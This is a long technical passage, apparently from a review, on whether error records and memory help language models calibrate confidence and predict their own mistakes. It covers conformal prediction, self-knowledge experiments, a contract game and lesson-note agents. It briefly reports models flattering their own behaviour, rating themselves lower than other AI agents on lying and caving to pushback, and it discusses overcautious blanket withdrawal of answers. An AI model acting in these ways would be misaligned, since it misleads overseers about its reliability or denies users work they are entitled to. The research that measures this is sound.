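Foster and Hart start from an existing forecaster's figures and replace each one with the average outcome on earlier occasions when it gave the same figure. If a model has given a figure of 90% on 33 occasions and was right on 25 of them, its next 90% becomes 76%. They proved that, in the long run, this deterministic method lowers the Brier score by at least the part of it due to miscalibration, for any sequence of outcomes. This is useful for an error record because it keeps the information in the model's figures about which questions are hard, though it can't add information those figures lack.

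Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, offer a different kind of guarantee. Their method turns a single prediction into a set, such as "30, 31 or 32 days", that should contain the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose the target is to miss 10% of the time. The method keeps one number, α, and a lower α produces larger sets. After each outcome it updates the number as follows:

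α(next) = α(now) + γ × (0.10 − miss), where miss is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it did not.

With the paper's step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so α can hold steady only if about one set in ten misses. Because α can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the actual miss rate after T outcomes differs from 10% by at most 181/T when α starts at 0.10. This bound is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 outcomes. After 100 outcomes it is more than 100 points, so the guarantee is useless for a short history.

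The bound holds without any assumption about how the data change. In tests on stock market volatility, the method stayed close to its target for all 12 stocks. A version with a fixed α was far from the target for some of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that a method could reach its target by choosing at random between full and empty sets. For a 10% miss rate, it could list every possible answer 90% of the time and none the other 10%. A system could also meet the target overall while missing far more often on dates. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a method whose guarantee also holds within each group the user specifies.

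### CLOSE, a memory without grades

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) describes a working system from November 2026 that carries out much of the loop without the grading step. It is for models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. When the model is about to mention a cup, the software prompts it separately to answer whether the image contains a cup, and reads the probability it gives to "yes". A small scoring program also checks the model's internal activity for warning signs. The software combines the two into a risk score and compares it with the scores of earlier mentions, which it keeps in memory. If the new score is among the riskiest 20%, for example, the software deletes the mention and makes the model continue without it.

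After each image, the software adds the new mentions to the memory. It updates the threshold every 10 images and retrains the scoring program every 100. On 500 test images with the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusing the riskiest 20% of mentions reduced mentions of absent objects from 431 to 183 and mentions of real ones from 1,232 to 1,198. Refusing 40% left 35 mentions of absent objects but also removed about a fifth of the mentions of real ones.

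The memory doesn't record whether the objects were really there, so CLOSE can control how often it refuses but not how often it is wrong, as Wang and Lai acknowledge. Its refusal rate stayed within 3.3 points of the target in 18 test runs. At a 20% setting, even a model that never made a mistake would lose about a fifth of its mentions. People could supply the missing error rates by checking a random sample of both refused and accepted mentions.

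The accumulated history also contributed little to the results. The scoring program needs only 100 to 200 unlabelled images to start, and training it further during use raised its AUROC by at most 0.016 in the four main comparisons. Most of the benefit came from asking the model a second question and acting on the answer, which requires no memory of past errors.

### Outcomes that never reach the record

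Some outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain "selective labels". A model can cause the same problem for itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems that receive an outcome only when their own score passes a threshold. If an error record leads a model to decline all date questions, the model stops producing new evidence about dates, so a later version that is good at dates would go on declining them.

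User feedback also gives a distorted sample. If a model gets 300 of 400 answers right, and users report half of the 100 wrong answers but confirm only one in twenty of the right ones, the record will contain 50 wrong answers and 15 right ones. The model's apparent accuracy will be 23% instead of 75%, and collecting more feedback in the same way won't correct this.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that never learns whether its predictions were right. On each question, it can either answer or ask for the true answer, but not both. The paper proves that the system can come close to a chosen success rate over T questions if it asks at random on a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of 1,000 or 1% of a million. Using the history to decide when to ask does not improve the worst-case guarantee. For an error record, the equivalent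 is to grade a random sample of questions, including some that the model would otherwise decline.

Many tasks have no reliable grader. A calendar program can check a count of days, but no similar tool can check a business strategy, and graders also make mistakes. In a long agent task, several actions may be reasonable at each step, so Hathidara scores the confidence stated at every step against whether the whole task succeeded. All the steps of one attempt therefore share a single outcome. A failed attempt with 30 steps should count as one graded result, because counting it as 30 would make the record look far more certain than it is.

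Some grades arrive late. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that people may take a long time to check answers to open-ended questions, and a system may not have room to track every pending prediction. If it drops the oldest ones, it loses the kinds of answer that take longest to check. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) adds that the standard form of Gibbs and Candès's update assumes each outcome arrives before the next update. A record should mark answers as ungraded until a result arrives, and not count them as right because nobody complained.

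### Old data and new models

A model update can make an error record misleading. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had retrained to reason before answering. The share of benign items that it flagged by mistake fell from 85% to 17%, while the share of harmful items that it missed rose from 8% to 21%. A note that the model flags too much would have been accurate for the original. The retrained version had mostly lost that error, and applying the note to it might have made it miss even more harmful items.

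The figures can also differ in scale between models. To refuse the riskiest 35% of mentions using only the "yes" probability, Wang and Lai needed a threshold of 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B, so a threshold stored for one model would be useless for the other.

Discarding old answers keeps a record current but makes it smaller. One compromise is to multiply the weight of every earlier answer by a discount factor d each time a new one arrives. The latest answer then has weight 1, the one before it d, the one before that d², and so on. An accuracy estimate from a long record weighted this way is about as precise as one from (1 + d)/(1 − d) equally weighted answers. The table shows what happens when a new version raises accuracy on dates from 75% to 90%.

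| Discount factor | Equivalent number of answers | Two standard errors at 75% accuracy | Average error in the estimate after 20 answers from the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 29 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.95 | 39 | 14 points | 5 points |
| 0.99 | 199 | 6 points | 12 points |

With a factor of 0.80, the old version's results soon stop affecting the record, but the estimate is too noisy to show a 15-point gap. With 0.99, the estimate is precise, but 20 answers after the version change it is still 12 points too low on average. A factor of 0.95 is barely precise enough to show the gap, and it removes about two thirds of the old error over the same 20 answers. For the user who asks one date question every five weeks, though, 20 answers would take nearly two years.

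Brom and Weigang tested several ways of coping with change. When the change made the model worse, rechecking the threshold in every new period kept the promised accuracy most often. Forgetting faster also helped, and combining it with a more elaborate statistical model of the change brought no further improvement.

If each entry includes the model version, the software can reduce the weight of earlier answers once, when the version changes. Suppose the old version got 25 date questions right and 8 wrong, and the new one gets 18 of its first 20 right. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, counting every answer fully gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. Discarding the old answers gives 86%, based on only 20 answers. Giving the old answers a weight of 0.3 makes them count as 7.5 right and 2.4 wrong, and the estimate is 83%.

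The best weight for the old version's record depends on how similar the two versions are. The developer can find this out by giving the new version some of the old questions. If the log also contains the correct answers, the developer can grade the new responses immediately. For questions like date counts, where the correct answer doesn't change, the developer can rebuild the record for the new version without waiting for users to ask them again.

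## Experiments on whether models can predict their own errors

A record of a model's errors is useful only if it adds to what the model can already work out about its own reliability. A model that could tell which of its date calculations were wrong, for example, would have little use for a log of earlier ones. Researchers have measured how well models predict their errors without help, and how much better they do when the context window includes graded past answers.

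### Whether a model knows more about its errors than an outsider does

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of a "yes" as the model's confidence. They also asked models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The models had some success at both tasks, and many later researchers treated confidence as something to elicit from a model's self-knowledge.

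But a model can predict its errors without self-knowledge. A teacher who knows that a chemistry question is hard can guess that a student they have never met will get it wrong. A better test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own results more accurately than another model predicts them.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test on Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models of similar size. They trained each model to predict both its own results and the other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. When both models could read Llama's answers, Qwen predicted which were correct better than Llama did, probably because Qwen answers more of the exam questions correctly (83.5%, against 78.3% for Llama). That advantage disappeared when the answers were hidden. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy,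 and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. If Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, always predicting "right" will also be about 78% accurate, so self-knowledge would be hard to detect from this comparison. Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns in other model families and in tests without training, and these support the conclusion more strongly.

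Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that ordinary test sets hide models' self-knowledge. They found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A sign that Llama will get a question right therefore also predicts fairly well that Qwen will, even if the sign reflects nothing specific to Qwen. To remove this effect, they separately analyzed the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

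For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the model's errors from internal activity at the end of the question, before any answer. One classifier used the model's own activity, and the others used the activity of different models reading the same question. Over all questions, the classifier using the model's own activity did no better than the others in mathematics, and it did better on factual questions for only one of the three models. On the questions where models disagreed, it predicted factual errors better by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it still had no advantage in mathematics.

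One explanation is that whether a model has retained a particular fact depends on its own training and shows only when the model tries to recall it. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers of the network onwards, which is consistent with this explanation. Any capable reader may find it easier to judge how difficult a mathematics problem is than whether a model has retained a fact.

The 5% advantage probably overstates how much this private information helps in practice. It comes from questions where two models disagree, which make up only about a fifth of the factual questions. On these, any sign that the other model knows the answer is misleading, so the outside classifiers do worse than they would on ordinary questions. The advantage also belongs to a classifier trained on internal activity, and the model itself may not be able to express the same information in a stated confidence.

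### Information that self-assessment cannot reach

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Agolli (2026) distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to decide whether to keep a conclusion, and the information its self-assessment can draw on. Experiments on language models suggest that a model can be sensitive to an error but unable to take it into account when it reviews its own reasoning, contrary to what people tend to assume.

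Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who compared a classifier reading a model's internal activity with the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. On one dataset, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 and the model's judgement 0.74. Agolli also cites Kumaran and colleagues (2025), who measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The model readily changed its answer when given contrary advice until this confidence reached a certain level, above which it abruptly became resistant.

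This affects how a model should treat a warning about its own record. Agolli imagines a reliable critic that warns an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each unsound one, it scores −800 by keeping them all and 0 by dropping them all. An agent with no other information should therefore drop them all.

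Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that its self-assessment can't access. The signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 140 conclusions, 95 of them sound, for a score of 50. An agent that discarded every conclusion its self-assessment flagged would lose those 50 points. Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment should prompt further checking rather than automatically overrule the answer.

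A record entry such as "wrong on most date questions" is a warning of this kind. A model that withdrew every date answer because of it would also discard the well-supported ones.

An error record could also make some of the hidden information usable. If 95 of the 140 logged conclusions that the agent kept after a warning proved sound (68%), the agent could use that figure in its self-assessment without reading the signal. Agolli accepts this use of a track record as long as someone has checked the kept conclusions against the facts.

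The argument shows that a system could work this way, but no one has shown that a current system works exactly this way. The experiments concern whether answers were correct, while Agolli's example needs a signal about whether the reasoning was sound, and a lucky guess can be correct without sound reasoning. Orgad and colleagues' classifiers also transferred poorly from one dataset to another.

### Learning from contracts that failed

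In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied models' predictions of their own success before and during a task, when there is still time to decline it. They first tested models without any record of past results. They gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench test and asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt. The prompt included a warning that failing after a positive prediction would be a very serious mistake.

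Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to fail them. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except for the Claude models, whose overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose.

Barkan and colleagues then turned the predictions into a game in which the model is a contractor. Each game consists of nine contracts, and each contract goes as follows:

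1. The software shows the model a programming task that pays $1 for correct code and costs $1 for incorrect code.
2. The model states its likelihood of success and accepts or declines.
3. If it accepts, it writes the code, and automatic tests decide whether the code is correct.
4. The software reports the result and the total profit so far, and offers the next contract. The earlier contracts, decisions and results all stay in the context window.

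The tasks included 271 that every model in the original line-up had solved and 193 that every one of them had failed. A game of nine contracts has 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts, and each model played one game for each sequence, so half of all contracts were solvable. On average, a model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even, while one that judged its own ability perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per game.

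Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline offers, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them, the same share as a perfect judge would. Its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

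Even after eight contracts, every model was still overconfident, with an average stated likelihood of success above 50% when only half of the tasks were solvable. Discrimination also changed little, with AUROC rising slightly for most models and falling for several of the smaller ones.

Profits could grow even when the models were hardly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, because profit also depends on which contracts a model accepts. The average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts a model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. Suppose a model states about 95% confidence on most solvable tasks and 80% on most unsolvable ones. Its estimates separate the two groups fairly well, but it makes no profit on average if it accepts both. If it starts declining anything below 90% after a few failures, it might accept 70%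 of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 20 cents per contract with the same ranking of tasks as before.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models mostly decided whether to accept a contract by applying a threshold to their own stated confidence, and that this threshold could depend on how much they had earned so far. Given their inflated estimates, the models chose almost rationally and were averse to risk, so a modest fall in confidence caused a large fall in the number of contracts they accepted. But Wang and colleagues (2026), whom Agolli cites, found that stated confidence did not guide models' decisions to abstain, even when penalties for error made abstaining the best choice. A developer would therefore have to test whether correcting the stated confidence changes what a given model does on a given task.

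The game is easier than using a real error record in some ways. The prompt instructs the model to treat a failed contract as a sign that "you were overconfident and should be more judicious in the future". Some of the caution may come from that instruction, and the researchers report no version of the game without it. All the original models also solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks, so the game tests whether a model can recognise generally hard work, not whether it can learn about a weakness of its own, such as getting dates wrong.

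Declined contracts also produce no result, so a model's history never shows that it has become too cautious. This is the selective-labels problem described earlier.

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues had models do a longer job, repairing faults in real software. The models attempted 499 tasks from a test called SWE-bench Verified and could use tools such as a command line up to 70 times per task. After each use, the model estimated its chance of completing the repair. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the model learned more about the task.

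Most of the models did not get better at predicting their own success as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. In four of the ten model configurations, all from OpenAI, the final estimate ranked successes above failures significantly better than the first one did. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their ranking, but then it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

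A model in this experiment saw the output of its tools but wasn't told whether its repair was correct. In the contract game, models were told after each attempt whether they had succeeded, and several became more cautious. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that a model can correct its confidence just by seeing more of its own ungraded work.

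### A game that scores confidence

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores the model's stated confidence, whereas the contract game rewards good decisions. *REHEARSE* uses a game that Andrew Critch designed in 2015 for training people. The model answers 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and states its confidence in each answer. The software then asks new questions on other subjects, with the scored history placed before each one.

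Each question has four options, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. If the model states confidence q, it scores 30 × log₂(4q) when it is right and 30 × log₂(4(1 − q)/3) when it is wrong. A model that guesses and states 25% confidence therefore scores zero either way. The model can state at most 99% confidence, because a wrong answer at 100% would score negative infinity.

This logarithmic rule is proper, like the Brier score. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected score, leaving out the constant factor of 30, is

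p × log₂(4q) + (1 − p) × log₂(4(1 − q)/3).

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). Setting this to zero gives p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), which simplifies to q = p. The slope always falls as q increases, so this point is the maximum. The table shows the scores for a model that is right 75% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
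|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +37.9 | −27.2 | +21.6 |
| 75% | +47.5 | −47.5 | +23.8 |
| 90% | +55.4 | −87.2 | +19.8 |
| 99% | +59.6 | −186.9 | −2.0 |

Raising confidence from 90% to 99% adds only about 4 points for each right answer but subtracts about 100 for each wrong one, so a few confident mistakes stand out in the history.

The history lists the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score for every round of the game, followed by the running accuracy, the running average confidence and a verdict on the model's calibration. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answers the first question wrongly at 80% confidence and loses 57 points. It answers the second correctly at 85% confidence and gains 53, and the verdict is "You are currently overconfident." After a correct third answer at 40% confidence, the verdict changes to well calibrated.

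Three answers are too few to justify either verdict. The software labels a model overconfident or underconfident if its average confidence differs from its accuracy by more than 5 points. Even after 50 rounds, a perfectly calibrated model with 65% accuracy would get one of those labels almost half the time, because the standard error is 6.7 points. In the full game, though, Llama's average confidence was 83% and its accuracy was 65%, an 18-point gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

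Fang and colleagues tested the method with four models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The complete method cut average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. Because it also adds the instruction "Let's think step by step", the researchers tested the history and the instruction separately.

| What the model received | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
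|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Game history | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The instruction alone accounts for 80% of the total fall in ECE. The history lowers ECE by 0.032 when the model answers directly and by 0.036 when it reasons first. With reasoning, the history also lowers AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677. The model's confidence therefore becomes more accurate on average but slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

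Much of the overall fall in ECE has little to do with self-knowledge. Without the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B got only 13% of the school mathematics problems right and Gemma-3-27B 30%, both with very high confidence. When they worked through the problems, their accuracy rose to 85% and 95%, which lowered their ECE by bringing accuracy closer to confidence. These two cases account for 64% of the fall in ECE across all 12 combinations of model and question set.

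Leaving them out makes the history look more useful. In the other ten combinations, average ECE is 0.222 with the question only, 0.192 with the history, 0.183 with the instruction and 0.144 with both. The history still lowers ECE by only 0.03 to 0.04, but here that is about as much as step-by-step reasoning does.

The history probably works as a general reminder to be less confident. It comes from questions about misconceptions, so it contains nothing about the model's errors in mathematics. Ten rounds worked about as well as 50, which would be surprising if the model were learning detailed patterns. Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro was worse with 100 rounds (0.382) than with 50 (0.329), although results varied a good deal between runs.

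The choice of scoring rule made little difference either. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that awards q − 0.25 for a right answer and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. The rule isn't proper, although they describe it that way, because a model that is right 75% of the time expects 0.5 × (q − 0.25), which is highest at maximum confidence. It therefore rewards the overconfidence that the game is meant to correct, yet average ECE was only 0.011 worse with it. The model only reads the history afterwards, so it can't practise for a higher score. The useful information in that history is the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is stated in the verdict under either rule.

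None of the published ablations shows whether the model needs its own history. A plain instruction to lower its confidence, or a replay of another model's game, might work just as well. The researchers also say their method needs no labelled calibration data, but the game depends on an answer key, so the method still requires a grader.

A record of answers to similar questions may help more than a general one. Xiao and colleagues stored about 10,000 graded answers from each model and retrieved the five most similar to the answer under review. Qwen3-32B then used these examples to estimate whether that answer was right. When it judged answers by Gemma3-27B, the examples lowered its ECE from 0.166 to 0.119 and raised its AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. For answers by Llama3.1-8B, its AUROC rose less, from 0.833 to 0.862. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit from the examples, so a model may need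 to be capable enough to use them.

Here the record improved discrimination, as sorting by subject did in the earlier ten-answer log, but the replayed game did not do so reliably. However, Qwen was judging other models' answers, not its own. The retrieved examples may also have helped it with the subject matter, since a graded answer about one treaty can contain facts relevant to a question about another.

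### Giving a model its measured history

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what a model and an outsider can each learn from the same record. They measured how 12 models and model settings behaved in nine evaluations of behaviors such as giving in to a user's pushback, lying under pressure and answering exam questions correctly. Each evaluation has several conditions. For exam questions, each condition is one MMLU subject, and the measured rate is the share of 20 questions the model gets right.

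A predictor estimates the rate for each condition, and its score is the Pearson correlation, r, between the predicted and measured rates. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship and negative if they move in opposite directions. Adding 20 points to every prediction leaves r unchanged, so r measures whether the predictor can tell the model's strong subjects from its weak ones and doesn't penalise overall overconfidence.

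Even a predictor that knew the true rates couldn't reach r = 1, because the measurements contain chance variation. If a model's true accuracy in law is 80%, its result on 20 questions will typically be off by about 9 points. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation such measurements allow. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar simulated measuring each rate twice, calculated how well the two sets agreed and took the square root. With an agreement of 0.64, for instance, the ceiling is 0.8, and a predictor with a correlation of 0.24 reaches 30% of the ceiling. They excluded cases with an agreement below 0.5.

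The table shows each method's average correlation over all the evaluations it applies to, and separately for exam accuracy, the only evaluation that is purely about right and wrong answers.

| Who predicts, and from what | All evaluations | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model, from its own measured history | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same history | +0.28 | +0.19 |
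| The model, from the exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model, from the same questions, about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| The average measured rate of the other models | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw their measured rates, but Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, made better use of the same history. The difference was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). Claude may be better at reading tables of rates than some of the models it was predicting. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of six smaller models read its own history and those of the five others. The models scored +0.24 when predicting their own behaviour and +0.25 when predicting the others'. The improvement came from the record itself, and models had no special ability to interpret their own.

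The best predictor by far of a model's exam accuracy in each subject was the average accuracy of the other models in that subject, which had a correlation of +0.83 with the model's own. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in accuracy between subjects is specific to one model. So a developer without a record for a new model could start with other models' error rates in each subject and adjust them as results come in.

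This is compatible with the private information that Ashuach and colleagues found. Two models can both be weak at law and still miss different legal questions. Results from other models can show which subjects need care, but they are less useful for judging whether this model remembers a particular case.

The history test is also harder than the task an error record would usually be used for. The models were given their results for some subjects and had to predict their accuracy in others. A model's scores in anatomy and physics may not help it much in predicting its score in law. A working record would normally contain earlier results in law, which the software could look up. The +0.10 for exam accuracy shows how badly models extrapolate from their record, but it is little evidence of how useful earlier results in the same subject would be.

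One finding is evidence against letting a model fill in its record from its own impressions. On evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate to be 15 points lower, on average, than the rate they gave for AI agents in general. On exam accuracy, the only evaluation where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons, which they had specified in advance.

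### What a supplied history leaves out

In all the experiments that used past results, the researchers themselves chose the questions, arranged the grading and put the results in the context window. The experiments mainly test the adjustment step from the earlier table of seven steps, which is whether the model responds sensibly to evidence already in its context window. Only Xiao and colleagues also tested retrieval, using software that searched thousands of graded answers for similar examples.

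The contract game puts nine contracts in one conversation, with the latest result immediately before the next decision. A deployed model would also have to use its history across conversations. The game can't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have saved a useful account of its failures when the conversation ended, or whether it would have found that account in a later session and given it as much weight as results from the same conversation. None of these experiments tested a history that was out of date because the model had changed.

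Whether more caution helps also depends on the mix of tasks. Half of the contracts were unsolvable, so a model that became much more cautious was moving in the right direction. If 95% of the tasks had been solvable, the same reaction to one or two early failures would have lost the model money.

Many of the models are also old. Ashuach and colleagues tested small models from 2024. The newest models in the contract game were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both played with their hidden reasoning switched off, because they could otherwise have solved the task before estimating their chance of solving it. The models in *REHEARSE* include Llama-3.1-8B, which benefited most from the history alone on some tests and was the most overconfident to begin with. o3-mini started with an ECE of only 0.101, and the history alone lowered it to 0.080.

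Blandfort and Pawar provide the most recent evidence, from models they queried between June and August 2026. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to describe their own behaviour, the correlation was only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. The models made these predictions without a record, so the result doesn't show whether these newer models would learn more from one.

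## Experiments with agents that write down lessons from failure

In the experiments above, researchers collected a model's past results and showed them to it. An agent in ordinary use would itself have to notice that an attempt had failed, work out why, write a note before the session ended, and find it when a similar task came up. Since 2023, researchers have tested agents that do this. Most of these agents keep lesson notes rather than outcome logs, and the tests measure whether they complete more tasks, not whether their confidence becomes more accurate.

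### How a failed attempt becomes a note

Later experiments followed the design of Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. An agent attempts a task and a grader reports the result. If the attempt failed, the agent rereads it, writes a short paragraph about what went wrong and what to do instead, and tries again with that paragraph in its context window. Because the agent returns to the same task, a note such as "the mug is in the second cabinet" can be enough. The note doesn't have to identify a kind of error or apply to any other task.

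Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, set a harder problem, in which tasks arrive one after another and the notes from one have to help with different ones. Their agent works as follows:

1. When a task arrives, the software searches for past tasks with a similar meaning and adds the notes from those tasks to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task, such as finding an old order on a shopping site.
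3. A model acting as judge reads the task and the agent's steps, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It has no answer key.
4. A model writes several notes about the attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. Successes supply strategies that worked, and failures supply pitfalls to avoid.
5. The software adds the notes to the store. It doesn't merge or delete any.

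On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the method raised the overall success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 54.0% to 57.4%. The agents also needed fewer steps.

### How much the failures contribute

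Ouyang and colleagues tested whether storing failures helped by running WebArena's shopping tasks with and without stored failures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did the same for two older memory systems, Synapse and AWM. Without any memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks.

| System | What it stores | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Past attempts, step by step | 40.6% | 41.7% |
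| AWM | Workflows taken from past attempts | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | Lesson notes | 46.5% | 49.7% |

ReasoningBank was the only one of the three to improve by more than about a point when it included failures, and AWM got worse. A workflow is a list of steps to follow, so one taken from a failed attempt may lead the agent to fail in the same way, whereas a lesson note can be phrased as a warning.

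These differences are small. With 187 shopping tasks, the rise from 46.5% to 49.7% is six more completed tasks, and AWM's fall is four fewer. If the two versions of ReasoningBank had different results on just ten tasks, eight of them better with failures and two worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. The store that includes failures also holds more notes, which makes the software more likely to find one from a closely related task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more notes, regardless of what they contain about errors.

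Notes on successes accounted for most of the benefit, adding 14 completed tasks to the 73 the agent completed without memory. Notes on failures added another six. No version of the experiment stored only notes on failures, so it can't show how much they would help on their own.

The judge's labels matched the true outcome for only 72.7% of attempts, so some successes were labeled as failures and vice versa. Success rates changed little across simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%.

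A single failed attempt also gives little indication of which step caused the failure. In an extended version, the agent made five attempts at each task, and the model compared them before writing its notes. The success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Comparing attempts is one way to tell a failure mode from a slip, since a step that appears in every failed attempt and no successful one is much more likely to be the cause than a step from one bad run. This method takes roughly five times as much work per task.

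### Notes that describe a kind of error

ReasoningBank looks up notes by how similar their tasks are to the current one. This works poorly for errors, because unrelated tasks can lead to the same mistake. An agent might miscount days when it books a hotel and again when it checks a warranty, but a search for notes about warranties won't find the one about hotels.

Two other designs come closer to a memory of failure modes. LearnActCoder sorts errors by type and sends each one to the component of the agent that can prevent it, since other components couldn't act on the lesson. In an agent with separate parts for planning, writing code and checking results, for instance, a note about misread questions would go to the planner, and a note about day counts to whichever part chooses between estimating and running code.

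M2Note stores an error pattern together with the conditions in which its remedy does not apply. For the running example, an entry might read: "Day counts across the end of February are often wrong. Use a calendar function. Exception: loan contracts that treat every month as 30 days." Without the exception, a model following the note would use the calendar function for such a loan and get the wrong answer. The exception also makes the entry easier to check later, because it shows what evidence would count against using the remedy.

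### Measuring what experience adds

A strong agent can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, released June 2026) therefore compares each agent with a copy that starts every problem with no memory of earlier ones. It defines the gain on a problem as the reward with memory minus the reward without it. A problem that is easy for the agent raises both rewards, so the difference isolates the contribution of experience.

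To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without).

An agent that scores 0.5 without memory and 0.6 with it, on a task with a maximum of 0.9, has a normalised gain of 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

The benchmark has six tasks, including forecasting disease outbreaks, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase. Each contains patterns that an agent can learn only through experience. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those 15 that it doesn't use. The database has obscure table names and odd conventions, such as listing electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. An agent that remembers them can answer later questions with far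 fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

The researchers tested several memory methods. The simplest keeps all past attempts in the context window. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes and sees them at every step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The table shows normalised gains for the three models they tested with more than one of these methods.

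| Model | Past attempts in context | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
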